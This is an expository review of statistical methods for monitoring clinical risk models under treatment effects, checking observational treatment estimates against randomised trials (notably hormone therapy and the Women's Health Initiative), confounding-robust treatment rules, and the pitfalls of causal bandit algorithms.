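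The method needs both exchangeability and positivity (some chance of each treatment for every kind of patient). A good, trusted score undermines positivity because doctors treat nearly everyone it flags and hardly anyone else. Suppose 500 low-risk patients each have a 95% chance of staying untreated and 500 high-risk patients each have a 5% chance. About 475 low-risk and 25 high-risk patients then go untreated, with weights close to 1 for the low-risk patients and 20 for the high-risk ones. These 500 outcomes give roughly as much precision as 95 equally weighted ones, and nearly all the noise comes from the 25 high-risk patients.

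Feng and colleagues simulated doctors with low, medium and high trust in the forecasts. A patient with a 70% forecast had a 50% chance of treatment at low trust, 70% at medium trust and over 99% at high trust. At high trust, the weighted monitor had no statistical power, even though the researchers gave it the true treatment probabilities. A real hospital would have to estimate these probabilities, and the estimates would go out of date whenever doctors' habits changed.

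Monitoring calibration only among untreated patients does not require the weights. This method keeps its false alarm rate even if some patients are certain to be treated, but it cannot detect a change that affects only those patients, because their outcomes without treatment are never observed.

### The cumulative sum chart

To detect a change in calibration, Feng and colleagues use a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a factory control chart from the 1950s. In the simplest case, the chart adds up the outcome minus the expected rate for each untreated patient. A patient with an expected rate of 30% adds 0.7 to the sum if the outcome occurs and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. While the calibration holds, the sum fluctuates around zero. If the true rate for such patients is 40%, the sum rises by 0.1 per patient on average, so the expected rise after 100 of them is 10, about twice the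 standard deviation of the sum.

Their version is called score-based, after a quantity that statisticians call the score and that has nothing to do with the risk score. It is the slope of the log-likelihood, and it shows in which direction the data would push the calibration curve if the curve could change. For a logistic model, the chart is

$$C(t) = \max_{t'} \Big\lVert \sum_{i=t'}^{t} (Y_i - p_i)\,Z_i \Big\rVert,$$

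where $Y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had the outcome and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the expected rate, and $Z_i$ contains the constant 1 and the forecast. The bars add up the absolute values of the two resulting sums. The second sum gives more weight to patients with high forecasts. If high forecasts have become too high and low ones too low, the plain deviations can cancel, but the weighted ones will not.

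The monitor takes the maximum over every possible starting point $t'$, so a long good record can't offset a recent run of bad forecasts. It estimates the expected rates from an initial stretch of patients, during which the hospital assumes nothing has changed, and updates them as more outcomes arrive. It compares each patient's outcome only with an estimate made from earlier patients. The drawback of updating is that the estimate gradually absorbs a shift that goes undetected for long enough.

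How high may $C(t)$ go before it counts as an alarm? A fixed limit would not work, because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing and some mixes produce noisier sums than others. Feng and colleagues recompute the limit as patients arrive:

1. They simulate many alternative histories with the same forecasts for the same untreated patients, but with outcomes drawn at random on the assumption that the calibration has not changed.
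2. They calculate the chart for each simulated history.
3. They set the limit so that a small, prearranged share of the histories crosses it at this step, and discard those histories.

With 10,000 simulated histories, a false alarm rate of 10% and 600 patients in batches of ten, about 17 histories cross the alarm threshold at each of the 60 steps, for a total of 1,000 by the end. A change in doctors' trust alters the simulated histories along with the real one, so it does not by itself cause false alarms.

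This guarantee is weaker than that of the betting monitors because it covers only a period fixed in advance, while a test martingale can run indefinitely. It is also only approximate when the expected rates have to be estimated. In the simulations, false alarms exceeded the limit when the initial sequence of patients was short.

### Detection when the model keeps learning

In their main simulations, Feng and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 10%. After 50 patients, they weakened the relation between inputs and outcomes by 80% in one case and by 50% in the other. The chart detected both shifts more often than the weighted monitor or a Bayesian monitor, which calculates the probability that a change has already happened.

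They then let the model retrain itself every ten patients, which sets up a race between the monitor and the repair. An earlier version of the paper, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, gives more of the figures. After the smaller shift, the model often recalibrated itself before the evidence was strong enough, and fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm. After the larger one, the alarm came first, though retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. (The published version describes this delay as not significant.)

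The absence of alarms is reassuring here only if the retraining worked. The researchers checked this on data with no shift. For a continually retrained logistic regression, the earlier version reports an alarm rate of about 10% when the monitor measured changes in percentage points and 16% when it measured them in log-odds. For gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible model, the rates were 19% and 24%. Some of these extra alarms were arguably correct, because the trees' forecasts did not stay perfectly calibrated.

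When the shift was largest among high-risk patients, more trust in the score usually delayed detection, because doctors who trust the score treat those patients and treatment removes them from the data. When the shift was largest at both ends of the risk range, trust made little difference, because low-risk patients are rarely treated, so many affected patients remained in the data. A hospital that expects a shift mainly among its high-risk patients should therefore not rely on data from untreated patients alone.

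### Nausea forecasts during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on 2,434 surgical patients from a UCSF registry. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to forecast nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, using data from January 2018 to May 2019. Patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs from a list. The researchers used the first 200 patients to set the baseline and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a false alarm rate of 20%.

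The chart and the Bayesian monitor both raised alarms in late 2020. They had begun to climb in May, so if the shift started then, they took about half a year to detect it. The researchers offer three explanations: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected patients' general health.

The first of these explanations is a problem for the method. If the department changed which patients got the drugs, the untreated group may have changed in ways the forecast did not capture, and the chart could have risen with no change in anyone's risk. The researchers assumed conditional exchangeability and could not check it. The test was also retrospective. Nobody was using the model to treat patients, so its forecasts could not have affected the data. The result is therefore better evidence that the chart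 can flag a change in hospital records than that it works when a score influences doctors.

When the model was retrained throughout, neither monitor raised an alarm. But this comparison began in October 2020, months after the apparent shift, and its baseline ran from July 2019 across the start of the pandemic, so it couldn't have shown whether retraining would have prevented the problem in May. The model was weak with or without retraining, which raised the area under the curve only from 0.54 to 0.59. This measure is the chance that a patient who became nauseous had a higher forecast than one who didn't, and guessing would give 0.50. The earlier version reported the figures as 0.59 and 0.63.

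### Leaving some treatment to chance

If the problem is that doctors choose whom to treat, the hospital could assign treatment at random for some patients, as in the lender's lottery for credit limits. This guarantees that some high-risk patients go untreated. In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) considered random assignment for nausea after surgery and suggested that hospitals might accept it because nausea does not threaten life.

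The harm from withholding treatment is easy to estimate. A single test needs about 136 untreated patients to detect a rise in untreated risk from 30% to 40% with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. If treatment halves the risk and everyone would otherwise get it, withholding it from 136 people causes about 20 extra cases at the old risk and 27 at the new one. Causing 20 extra cases to find out whether the forecasts still work may be acceptable when the outcome is nausea after an operation, but not when it is septic shock.

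Randomising treatment also helps detection less than one might expect. In the simulations, randomisation still favoured the treatment that the model recommended, but less strongly than doctors did. It sped up detection of changes in risk under treatment but slowed detection of changes in risk without treatment, because doctors had left more patients untreated than randomisation did.

The choice of what to monitor made a larger difference. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, moved the problem to hospital readmissions, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. They compared three criteria, each with randomised and with ordinary data:

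- The model's predictive values should stay above a threshold. These are the share of "high-risk" patients who do return and the share of "low-risk" patients who don't.
- The predictive values should stay above a threshold in each of several chosen subgroups.
- Forecasts should not be over-confident in any subgroup, meaning that the true risk should not lie closer to 50% than the forecast by more than 2 points. A forecast of 30% fails if the true risk is 35%, but passes if it is 25%.

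Across twelve simulated shifts, the over-confidence criterion consistently had the most power among the methods that adjusted for treatment. It compares each patient's outcome with the forecast for the treatment they received, so it needs no weights or preliminary study of doctors' habits. It also worked about as well with ordinary data as with randomised data. The researchers concluded that ordinary data were a reasonable choice for this model, provided somebody first checked its calibration in the subgroups. They still had to assume exchangeability, which randomisation would have ensured.

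A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was erratic. It was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm, because effective follow-up makes a model's warnings look wrong from the day of deployment, so the monitor was already close to an alarm before anything had changed.

A gentler option, which Feng and colleagues mention in the 2022 version, is to hide the alert for a random share of patients when this is ethical. Doctors can still treat anyone who looks ill, so these patients lose only the help of the score. The hospital learns less about untreated risk, because doctors still choose whom to treat, but it can fairly compare care with and without the alerts.

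Neither lottery corrects errors in how staff record outcomes. A nurse who has seen a high nausea forecast may ask about nausea and record it more often, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it is. In the randomised design for surgery, an expert panel would decide who had been nauseous.

### Deciding whether to switch a score off

A hospital often needs to know something simpler than whether its forecasts are calibrated, namely whether patients are better off with the score than without it. Boeken and colleagues call this difference the deployment effect:

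$$\tau = E[Y \mid \text{score in use}] - E[Y \mid \text{score not in use}].$$

While the score is running, the hospital observes only the first term. They prove that the second cannot be worked out from such data without a randomised experiment or further assumptions. Their solution requires extra variables that account for the score's whole influence on the outcome, recorded both when the score is in use and when it is not. The treatment given is the natural choice for such a variable.

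In the opening example, 15% of treated and 30% of untreated patients develop septic shock. If doctors without the score would treat only 10% of these patients, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 30% = 28.5%. The observed rate is 22.5%, so the score prevents 60 cases per 1,000 patients. A naive monitor would still have reported the score as badly miscalibrated. This calculation assumes that treated and untreated patients were comparable. If doctors tend to treat the patients who look more ill, the treated group's rate is too high and the untreated group's too low for this calculation.

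*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital deactivated a widely used sepsis-alert model, made by Epic Systems, in April 2020. The chair of the hospital's committee on clinical AI co-wrote the letter. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing spurious alerts. Doctors and nurses went back to their own judgement, which is the simplest form of fallback rule.

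Staff on the ward notice immediately when a model raises too many alerts. They get no such signal when it fails to flag patients whose risk has risen, and better treatment can hide that failure in the outcomes as well. The cautious response would be to lower the threshold and treat more people. But more antibiotics also cause harm, and if doctors treat the entire 30% group, the hospital has no untreated patients left from whom it could learn when the danger has passed.

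### What the FDA asks for

American device regulation has been weak on monitoring after approval. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that the FDA approved between January 2015 and December 2020, which found that most evaluations took place before deployment and hardly any after. The agency's quality rules require manufacturers to monitor production so that devices conform to their specifications, and Feng and colleagues note that this requirement covers software that learns from data. The rules do not specify which measure of performance to track or how to account for treated patients.

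In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control a device's risks describe their monitoring plan when they apply for approval, including how they will detect and respond to changes in performance. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure how well these devices perform in real use, and what should trigger a closer look. Neither document requires manufacturers to monitor their devices. A manufacturer could submit a plan that compares forecasts with the outcomes of all patients, which would look thorough but have the fault shown in the opening table.

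## Treatment effects from patient records checked against randomised trials

The hospital monitors relied on treated and untreated patients being comparable, which nobody can confirm from patient records alone. Analysts can use a randomised trial as an outside check. They estimate a treatment's effect from the records, as a forecast of what the trial would find, and compare it with the actual result.

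### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy relieves hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s, observational studies, in which researchers only record who takes a treatment and how they fare, began to suggest that it also prevented heart disease. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. A 1998 analysis that pooled these studies estimated that women taking oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of other women (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84).

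The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the same combination or a placebo. The hazard ratio (roughly, the ratio of the two groups' event rates) was 1.29, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.63. The treated group therefore had almost a third more cases than the placebo group, although doctors had expected a third fewer. On a logarithmic scale, the two estimates are about four standard errors apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

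The detection delay was long. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* recounts that the trial began in 1993 and that its organisers stopped this part in 2002, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years. Kallus and Zhou (2018) report in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that prescriptions then fell by 80%.

Confounding is one explanation for why the observational studies were so far off. If women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with, they would have had fewer heart attacks anyway.

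The results may also differ because of when women started hormones. Most women in the trial started long after menopause, whereas women in ordinary care usually start near it. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's relative risks as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it. Hormones may protect healthy arteries but harm diseased ones, though the evidence is mixed. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* describes a substudy in which women in their fifties who took oestrogen had less calcium in their coronary arteries. It also describes a separate trial in newly menopausal women that found no significant difference. Even a relative risk of 0.89 is a much smaller benefit than the observational studies found, so timing probably explains only part of the gap.

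Study design can also produce a gap between observational and trial results. *Bias in Observational Studies* reanalysed the trial's breast cancer data as if they came from an observational study, keeping the women and their cancers the same throughout. The hazard ratio rose from 1.10 to 1.27 when follow-up was shorter and started later, to 1.48 when women who began hormones during the study stayed in the comparison group, and to 1.68 when the length of use was recorded in retrospect.

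If confounding caused the gap, doctors should distrust the observational estimate for everyone, but if timing caused it, the estimate may be right for women who start treatment early. The trial tested only one oral formulation, and its results may not apply to newer ones, according to *Hormone replacement therapy and cardiovascular risk in postmenopausal women*.

### Comparing the effects in every subgroup

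The simplest check compares the average effect estimated from the records with the average effect in the trial, but it can miss large errors. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points for both men and women, but the estimates from the records are 10 points for men and zero for women. With equal numbers of men and women, both averages are 5 points.

Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, proposed a test that looks for disagreement in any subgroup. It rests on three main assumptions:

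- Within the records, treated and untreated patients with the same inputs are comparable, and each had some chance of either treatment.
- The trial assigned treatment properly at random.
- Patients with the same inputs benefit equally, on average, in both populations, and every kind of trial patient also appears in the records.

If these hold, the two estimates must agree, apart from chance, for every combination of inputs $X$. Let $\psi_1$ be a patient-level estimate of the effect that uses outcomes from the records, and $\psi_0$ one that uses outcomes from the trial. Each is extremely noisy for a single patient but right on average. In a trial with even odds of treatment, for example, one can count each treated patient's outcome as plus twice its value and each untreated patient's as minus twice its value, and the average is the treatment effect. With $\psi = \psi_1 - \psi_0$, the assumptions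 imply

$$E[\psi \mid X] = 0.$$

This is a conditional moment restriction, a requirement that an average be zero for every value of the inputs. To search for violations, the test compares all pairs of patients:

$$\hat M^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \psi_i\, k(x_i, x_j)\, \psi_j.$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two patients' inputs are. If the estimates agree everywhere, similar patients have a mix of positive and negative values of $\psi$, so their products tend to cancel. If the records overstate the benefit for older men, the values for older men tend to be positive, so their products add up. The researchers resample the data to find how large the sum could get by chance. Averaging $\psi$ over patients similar to a given one produces a "witness function", which shows where the disagreement is greatest.

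The test compares treatment effects rather than outcomes, which avoids some needless rejections. In a trial of intensive blood-pressure control, patients with kidney disease had worse outcomes than other patients, but the treatment's effect on them was not significantly different. If kidney disease were more common among the patients in the records but unrecorded, outcomes would differ between the records and the trial while the treatment effects still agreed.

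### Experiments with infants and the Women's Health Initiative

Hussain and colleagues first used inputs from a trial of home visits to 985 premature infants and simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true effects. They then hid confounders from the test. The test kept false rejections close to the intended 5% and detected hidden confounders more often than a comparison of average effects did, especially when the confounding was weak. Testing four subgroups chosen in advance worked worst, because the estimates disagreed in other subgroups.

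They then used real data from the Women's Health Initiative, which had also followed a separate group of women outside the trial. The outcome was whether a woman had any of several events within seven years, including heart disease, stroke, some cancers, hip fracture and death. They made hormones look safer by randomly dropping some of the women who had not taken hormones and had no event. The table shows how often each test rejected the observational data.

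| Chance of dropping each such woman | All subgroups searched | Average effect | Preset subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 32% | 17% |
| 5% | 67% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 94% | 88% | 67% |
| 15% | 100% | 98% | 91% |

The search was the most sensitive test for added bias, but only slightly more sensitive than the simple average. The first row is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the original data met the assumptions. With a rejection rate of 29%, most of the rejections could be false alarms, or the test could have missed most of the failures.

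The analysis also counted women who left the study early as having had no event. *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (Demirel, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) examined other shortcuts for handling dropout. In simulations where the observational data were sound, tests that dropped these patients or treated their last visit as the event rejected the data in at least 90% of runs. A test that modelled the dropout rejected them in at most 2.5%. On the Women's Health Initiative data, the test that modelled dropout rejected the unaltered observational study in six of ten splits of the data. This is stronger evidence of a real disagreement, but the test adds assumptions about why women dropped out, and a false one could also explain the rejections.

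A rejection shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. In the hormone case, confounding would violate the first assumption and an unrecorded difference in timing would violate the third, but the test result would be the same. The analyst can learn more by adding time since menopause as an input. If timing explains the whole gap, the gap should disappear among women who started hormones equally long after menopause. If a gap remains, something else is wrong too.

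### Why passing the test proves so little

A test may find no bias in the records because there is none, because the trial was small, or because the bias affects patients whom the trial barely covers. A hospital would prefer a test in which the records are treated as biased until the data show otherwise. Regulators use this approach for generic drugs, requiring makers to show that the generic works almost the same as the original.

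Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that no such test can work here without further assumptions. Let $\tau(x)$ be the true effect for patients with inputs $x$, and $\hat\omega(x)$ the estimate from the records. The correction the records need is

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \tau(x) - \hat\omega(x).$$

Suppose the hospital wants to confirm that this correction stays within chosen limits for practically every patient. By their theorem, any test with at most a 5% chance of approving records that break the limits also has at most a 5% chance of approving records that stay within them. Such a test is no more likely to approve acceptable records than a rule that ignores the data and approves one set of records in 20 at random.

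The proof uses spikes. Take any situation in which the correction is within the limits, and change it so that it shoots far outside them for a tiny sliver of patients. If the sliver is one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has a 90% chance of including none of them. The sliver can be made as thin as one likes, until the trial data from the two situations are practically indistinguishable. A test that often approved the sound records would then approve the bad ones almost as often. (The earlier result about testing for concept shift with continuous inputs has a similar basis.)

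For the same reason, a trial can put a lower limit on the strength of confounding, but never a useful upper limit. Tests that try to reject the records are limited too, because at any sample size there are some violations they detect no more often than they raise false alarms.

The theorem concerns guarantees for nearly every individual and applies only when the inputs vary continuously. A bias that affects one patient in 10,000 hardly changes the average result of treating everyone, and a trial can estimate that average well. If the only input were one of two age bands, a large enough trial could also validate the estimate for each band. The theorem is a more serious obstacle to personalised treatment, which uses many detailed inputs to decide who gets a drug.

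### Assuming that the bias changes smoothly

The remedy is to rule out spikes by assumption. An earlier method assumed that the correction was a linear function of the inputs. Fawkes and colleagues instead assume it is drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves in which similar inputs usually have similar values. If the records overstate the benefit by 4 points for patients aged 60, they then probably overstate it by about 4 points for patients aged 61. The method learns the correction from the trial and adds it to the estimate from the records. Its intervals widen for patients unlike those in the trial. Under the Gaussian process assumption, the researchers derive bounds that hold for all patients at once with high probability.

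The researchers tested the method on simulated data with ten inputs and 1,000 trial patients, and again with inputs from the infant trial and 400 trial patients. It predicted the true effects more accurately than two other Gaussian-process methods. However, its 95% intervals for individual effects contained the true effect only 78.5% of the time in the first test and 83.1% in the second, even though the researchers had drawn the correction from a Gaussian process, as the method assumes. The bounds in their theorem are wider than these intervals. A hospital that relied on the stated 95% would be too confident. Real biases also may not be smooth. For example, if a hospital sends everyone over 75 to a different ward, the bias could jump at that age.

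### Comparing hospitals when there is no trial

Many treatments have no trial to compare with. In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) instead use records from several environments, such as hospitals or regions. They assume that how doctors choose treatments and how patients respond vary independently between environments. If so, knowing that a hospital gives a treatment to unusually many patients should not help predict how its patients respond.

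Hidden confounding can break this independence. Suppose some hospitals have sicker patients, but the records do not include severity. Doctors there treat a larger share of patients, and both treated and untreated patients do worse than their recorded characteristics would suggest. Hospitals with higher treatment rates then tend to have worse outcomes.

For each hospital, the test fits one model of who gets treated and another of the outcome given treatment and inputs. It then measures how strongly the coefficients of the two models vary together across hospitals. To estimate how much of this association could be due to chance, it refits the models on resampled data and shuffles the treatment coefficients between hospitals.

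Karlsson and Krijthe tried this on US twin births from 1989 to 1991, using the state of birth as the environment and simulating the treatments and outcomes. The test detected the hidden confounding more often than two alternatives when some of the five confounders were hidden, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when all five were recorded. It also works when the treatment's effect differs between environments, whereas a test that assumes the effect carries over from one environment to another raised false alarms in that case. In other simulations, adding environments increased the test's power faster than adding patients to each environment.

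The test depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. If hospitals with bad outcomes respond by treating more aggressively, the coefficients will vary together even when the records include every confounder, which causes a false alarm. Models that are too simple also cause false alarms. If neither treatment habits nor the hidden factor differs between hospitals, the test will miss the confounding. The paper recommends accepting both assumptions when the test does not reject them, which is too generous given that the test can miss confounding.

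### Falsifying a simulated patient

A digital twin is a simulation meant to forecast how a real process will respond to different actions. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to test one against ordinary records even if hidden factors influenced who got which treatment. Records cannot prove that the twin is correct, because they never show what would have happened under the treatments that patients did not get, but they do limit what could have happened.

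The limits come from a 1990 result by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 60% of a group of patients received a certain dose, and their heart rate afterwards averaged 90 beats a minute. If heart rates in this group always lie between 60 and 120, the average if everybody had received the dose must lie between

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 60 = 78 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 120 = 102.$$

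A twin that forecasts an average of 110 is wrong, however doctors chose their patients, but one that forecasts 95 may be right or wrong. The limits are narrow only when most patients got the treatment in question, which is rare for long sequences of treatments. Cornish and colleagues therefore extended the result to patients whose condition developed in a particular way during treatment, because doctors often treat such patients alike.

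They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of 11,677 sepsis patients in intensive care. They used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities in the first four hours of care, and the rest to test them. The treatments were fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Pulse failed at least one test for ten of the quantities, with the chance of any false rejection held to 5%. Its predictions were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. For chloride, 24 of 94 hypotheses were rejected, compared with 1 of 46 under Manski's original limits.

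Comparing the twin's forecasts directly with the observed patients would have been misleading. In one example, the forecasts were close to the observed averages but fell outside the limits. In another, they were further from the averages but could still have been right.

A rejection here is easier to interpret than one in a comparison with a trial, because the method does not assume that the records are unconfounded. If the patients are independent draws from one population, a rejection must mean that the twin is wrong. However, the researchers cut off each quantity at the 20th and 80th percentiles to keep the limits narrow, so the tests concern averages of these trimmed values. A twin that passed could also become wrong if the patients or their care later changed.

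### Leaving current practice only on strong evidence

Kallus and Zhou give a method for hospitals that suspect confounding but still have to choose a treatment rule. The hospital sets a limit on how strong the confounding could be, and the method searches for a rule that beats current practice under every pattern of confounding within that limit.

The limit, $\Gamma$, applies to the odds of treatment. If patients with the same records have an even chance of treatment and $\Gamma$ = 2, hidden factors may shift an individual's odds to anything between 1:2 and 2:1, so the true chance lies between a third and two thirds. Each possible set of true chances gives the patients different weights $w_i$. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) summarises the worst-case regret of a new rule $\pi$ compared with current practice $\pi_0$ as

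$$R_\Gamma(\pi; \pi_0) = \max_{w} \frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is patient $i$'s contribution to the estimated extra harm from the new rule. The method picks the rule with the smallest worst case. Current practice has a regret of zero against itself, so a rule that could do worse than current practice within the limit never wins, apart from sampling error.

Even weak confounding can explain an apparent benefit. Suppose half of a group of similar patients get a drug, and 60% of them recover, compared with 50% of the others, so the drug seems to raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. Now suppose the drug does nothing, and 55% of all the patients would recover with or without it. If doctors treat 6 in 11 of those patients and 4 in 9 of the rest, perhaps because they prefer to treat patients who look strong, the records will show the same recovery rates.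 Hidden factors here change the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.25. A hospital that considers such confounding possible should keep its current practice of not giving the drug.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a general version of this. If the rule can take any form, the best rule by this worst-case standard keeps the current decision for every type of patient whose possible treatment effects include zero.

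Kallus and Zhou tested their method on partly simulated data built from the Women's Health Initiative. Rules learned from the observational data by assuming no confounding did harm when evaluated on the trial, while the robust method could improve on current practice.

The data do not determine $\Gamma$, and Fawkes and colleagues proved that a trial can show only that a chosen value is too low. Somebody therefore has to judge how much doctors could have known that the records omit. The method also uses current practice as its baseline. In the 1990s, a clinic that routinely prescribed hormones would have needed strong evidence to stop, so the method could have prolonged a harmful treatment. Treating nobody is a safer baseline when the treatment itself is in doubt.

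### A margin for patients the trial left out

A hospital can also set the margin directly from a trial. Suppose a drug's benefit, estimated from patient records, is a 5-point rise in the recovery rate among patients under 75, but a trial in the same age range finds a rise of only 1 point. The records overstated the benefit by 4 points. The hospital has only the records for older patients, because the trial excluded them. A cautious rule is to use the 4-point error as the margin and treat an older group only if its estimated benefit is larger than that.

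This rule assumes bounded bias, which here means that the records overstate the benefit for older patients by no more than they do for younger ones. The trial cannot test this because it included no older patients. The assumption also measures bias in points, though bias could just as well be proportional. The table compares the two measures for three groups of older patients.

| Benefit estimated from records | Lowest benefit if the records overstate by at most 4 points | Benefit if the records overstate fivefold |
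|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −1 | 0.6 |
| 6 points | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 6 | 2 |

If the overstatement is fivefold, the cautious rule needlessly denies the drug to the first group. Trial results for several age groups could help the hospital choose between the two assumptions, but a single average cannot.

The margin should also allow for chance. If the trial's estimate has a standard error of 1 point and the records' estimate is practically exact, the overstatement could plausibly be as large as 5.6 points, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. With that margin, the hospital would still treat the group in the table with an estimated benefit of 6 points, but only just. If doctors choose older patients for the drug mainly by how fit they look, the overstatement in that group might be 7 points, in which case the treatment would lower its recovery rate by 1 point. To rule that out, the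 hospital would need to randomise treatment among some of its older patients.

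## An algorithm that tests a causal shortcut while using it

Patient records contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely choose. An algorithm that picks the actions itself can collect this evidence by trying each one, but inferior actions give worse results on average. Statisticians study this trade-off in bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round, the algorithm picks one action and observes the reward for that action alone. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. The planned number of rounds, $T$, is the horizon.

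A standard solution, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), gives each action $a$ an optimistic estimate. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can be

$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the action's average reward so far and $n(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. UCB always picks the action with the highest estimate, which has either done well or had few trials. With $|A|$ actions, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{|A|T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions.

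Learning about every action separately is slow when there are many. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an email campaign in which a marketer can vary the length of the subject line, the template, the time of day, the product and the type of message. If each has three settings and the marketer can also leave any of them alone, there are $4^5$ = 1,024 possible actions.

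### Pooling data from different actions

The problem becomes easier if actions affect the reward only through a variable $Z$ that the algorithm observes after acting. *Causal Discovery for Causal Bandits utilizing Separating Sets* (de Kroon, Belgrave and Mooij, 2020) describes a game in which pressing a button makes an animal appear on a screen, and the score depends only on the animal. If a giraffe scores 10 after button A and 5 after button B, the natural estimate for a giraffe is 7.5, whichever button produced it. Each button's results therefore improve the estimate for the other.

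In general, if $Y$ is the reward, the average reward of an action is then

$$\mu_a = \sum_z E[Y \mid Z=z]\; P(Z=z \mid a).$$

Only the second factor depends on the action. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, C-UCB, assumes that factor is known. It estimates the first factor from every round in which $Z$ had the value $z$, adds a margin for uncertainty as UCB does, and picks the action with the highest total. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{|Z|T}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of values that $Z$ can take. If only two of the marketer's five variables affected the reward directly, the algorithm would have to learn about nine combinations instead of 1,024 actions, and the bound on regret would be about a tenth as large.

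Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, call an environment conditionally benign if the distribution of the reward, given $Z$, is the same for every action. Suppose $Z$ records whether a customer opens the email. The condition fails if the subject line also affects sales directly, as a misleading one could by persuading people to open the email and then annoying them. It can also fail without a direct effect. If only keen customers open an email with a dull subject line, those who open it will buy more than those who open other emails.

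Hidden factors that influenced the choice of action caused problems in patient records. Here the algorithm chooses the action itself, so such a factor no longer influences the choice, and it does no harm if it has no effect on $Z$.

### How pooling can favour the worse drug

Suppose a hospital uses such an algorithm to choose between two drugs for a long sequence of patients, and learns each patient's outcome before treating the next. $Z$ is 1 if the patient's fever has gone after a day and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers within a week.

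| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fever gone after a day | 90% | 10% |
| Recovery if the fever has gone | 70% | 100% |
| Recovery if it has not | 40% | 70% |
| Recovery overall | 67% | 73% |

Drug 2 is better, but it mostly works without reducing the fever. After equal numbers of trials, nine in ten patients whose fever has gone took drug 1, so the pooled recovery rate for this group is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%. For everyone else it is 67%. C-UCB combines these rates with each drug's effect on fever and forecasts recovery rates of 72.4% for drug 1 and 67.6% for drug 2, so it wrongly ranks drug 1 higher.

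The forecast for drug 2 gets worse with more data because C-UCB keeps choosing drug 1. Drug 1's patients make up a growing share of the data behind both pooled rates, which fall towards 70% and 40%. The forecast for drug 2 therefore falls towards 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%. The average of drug 2's own results would stay near 73%, but C-UCB does not use it.

The hospital loses six recoveries per 100 patients for as long as the algorithm runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of actions greater than one. In their construction, C-UCB's long-run regret is at least 1/120 per round, even if it is given the exact effect of each action on $Z$ and however wide its margins are. Such regret is linear, meaning that it doubles when the number of rounds doubles. UCB's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks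 towards zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that other causal bandit algorithms are vulnerable too, because they rule out actions by assumption instead of by evidence. One such algorithm is for what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a parallel bandit, in which several independent variables affect the reward. The algorithm spends half its rounds observing the variables without intervening, then tries the settings that rarely occurred. Newer algorithms also make such assumptions. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), for example, assumes a causal graph without hidden confounders.

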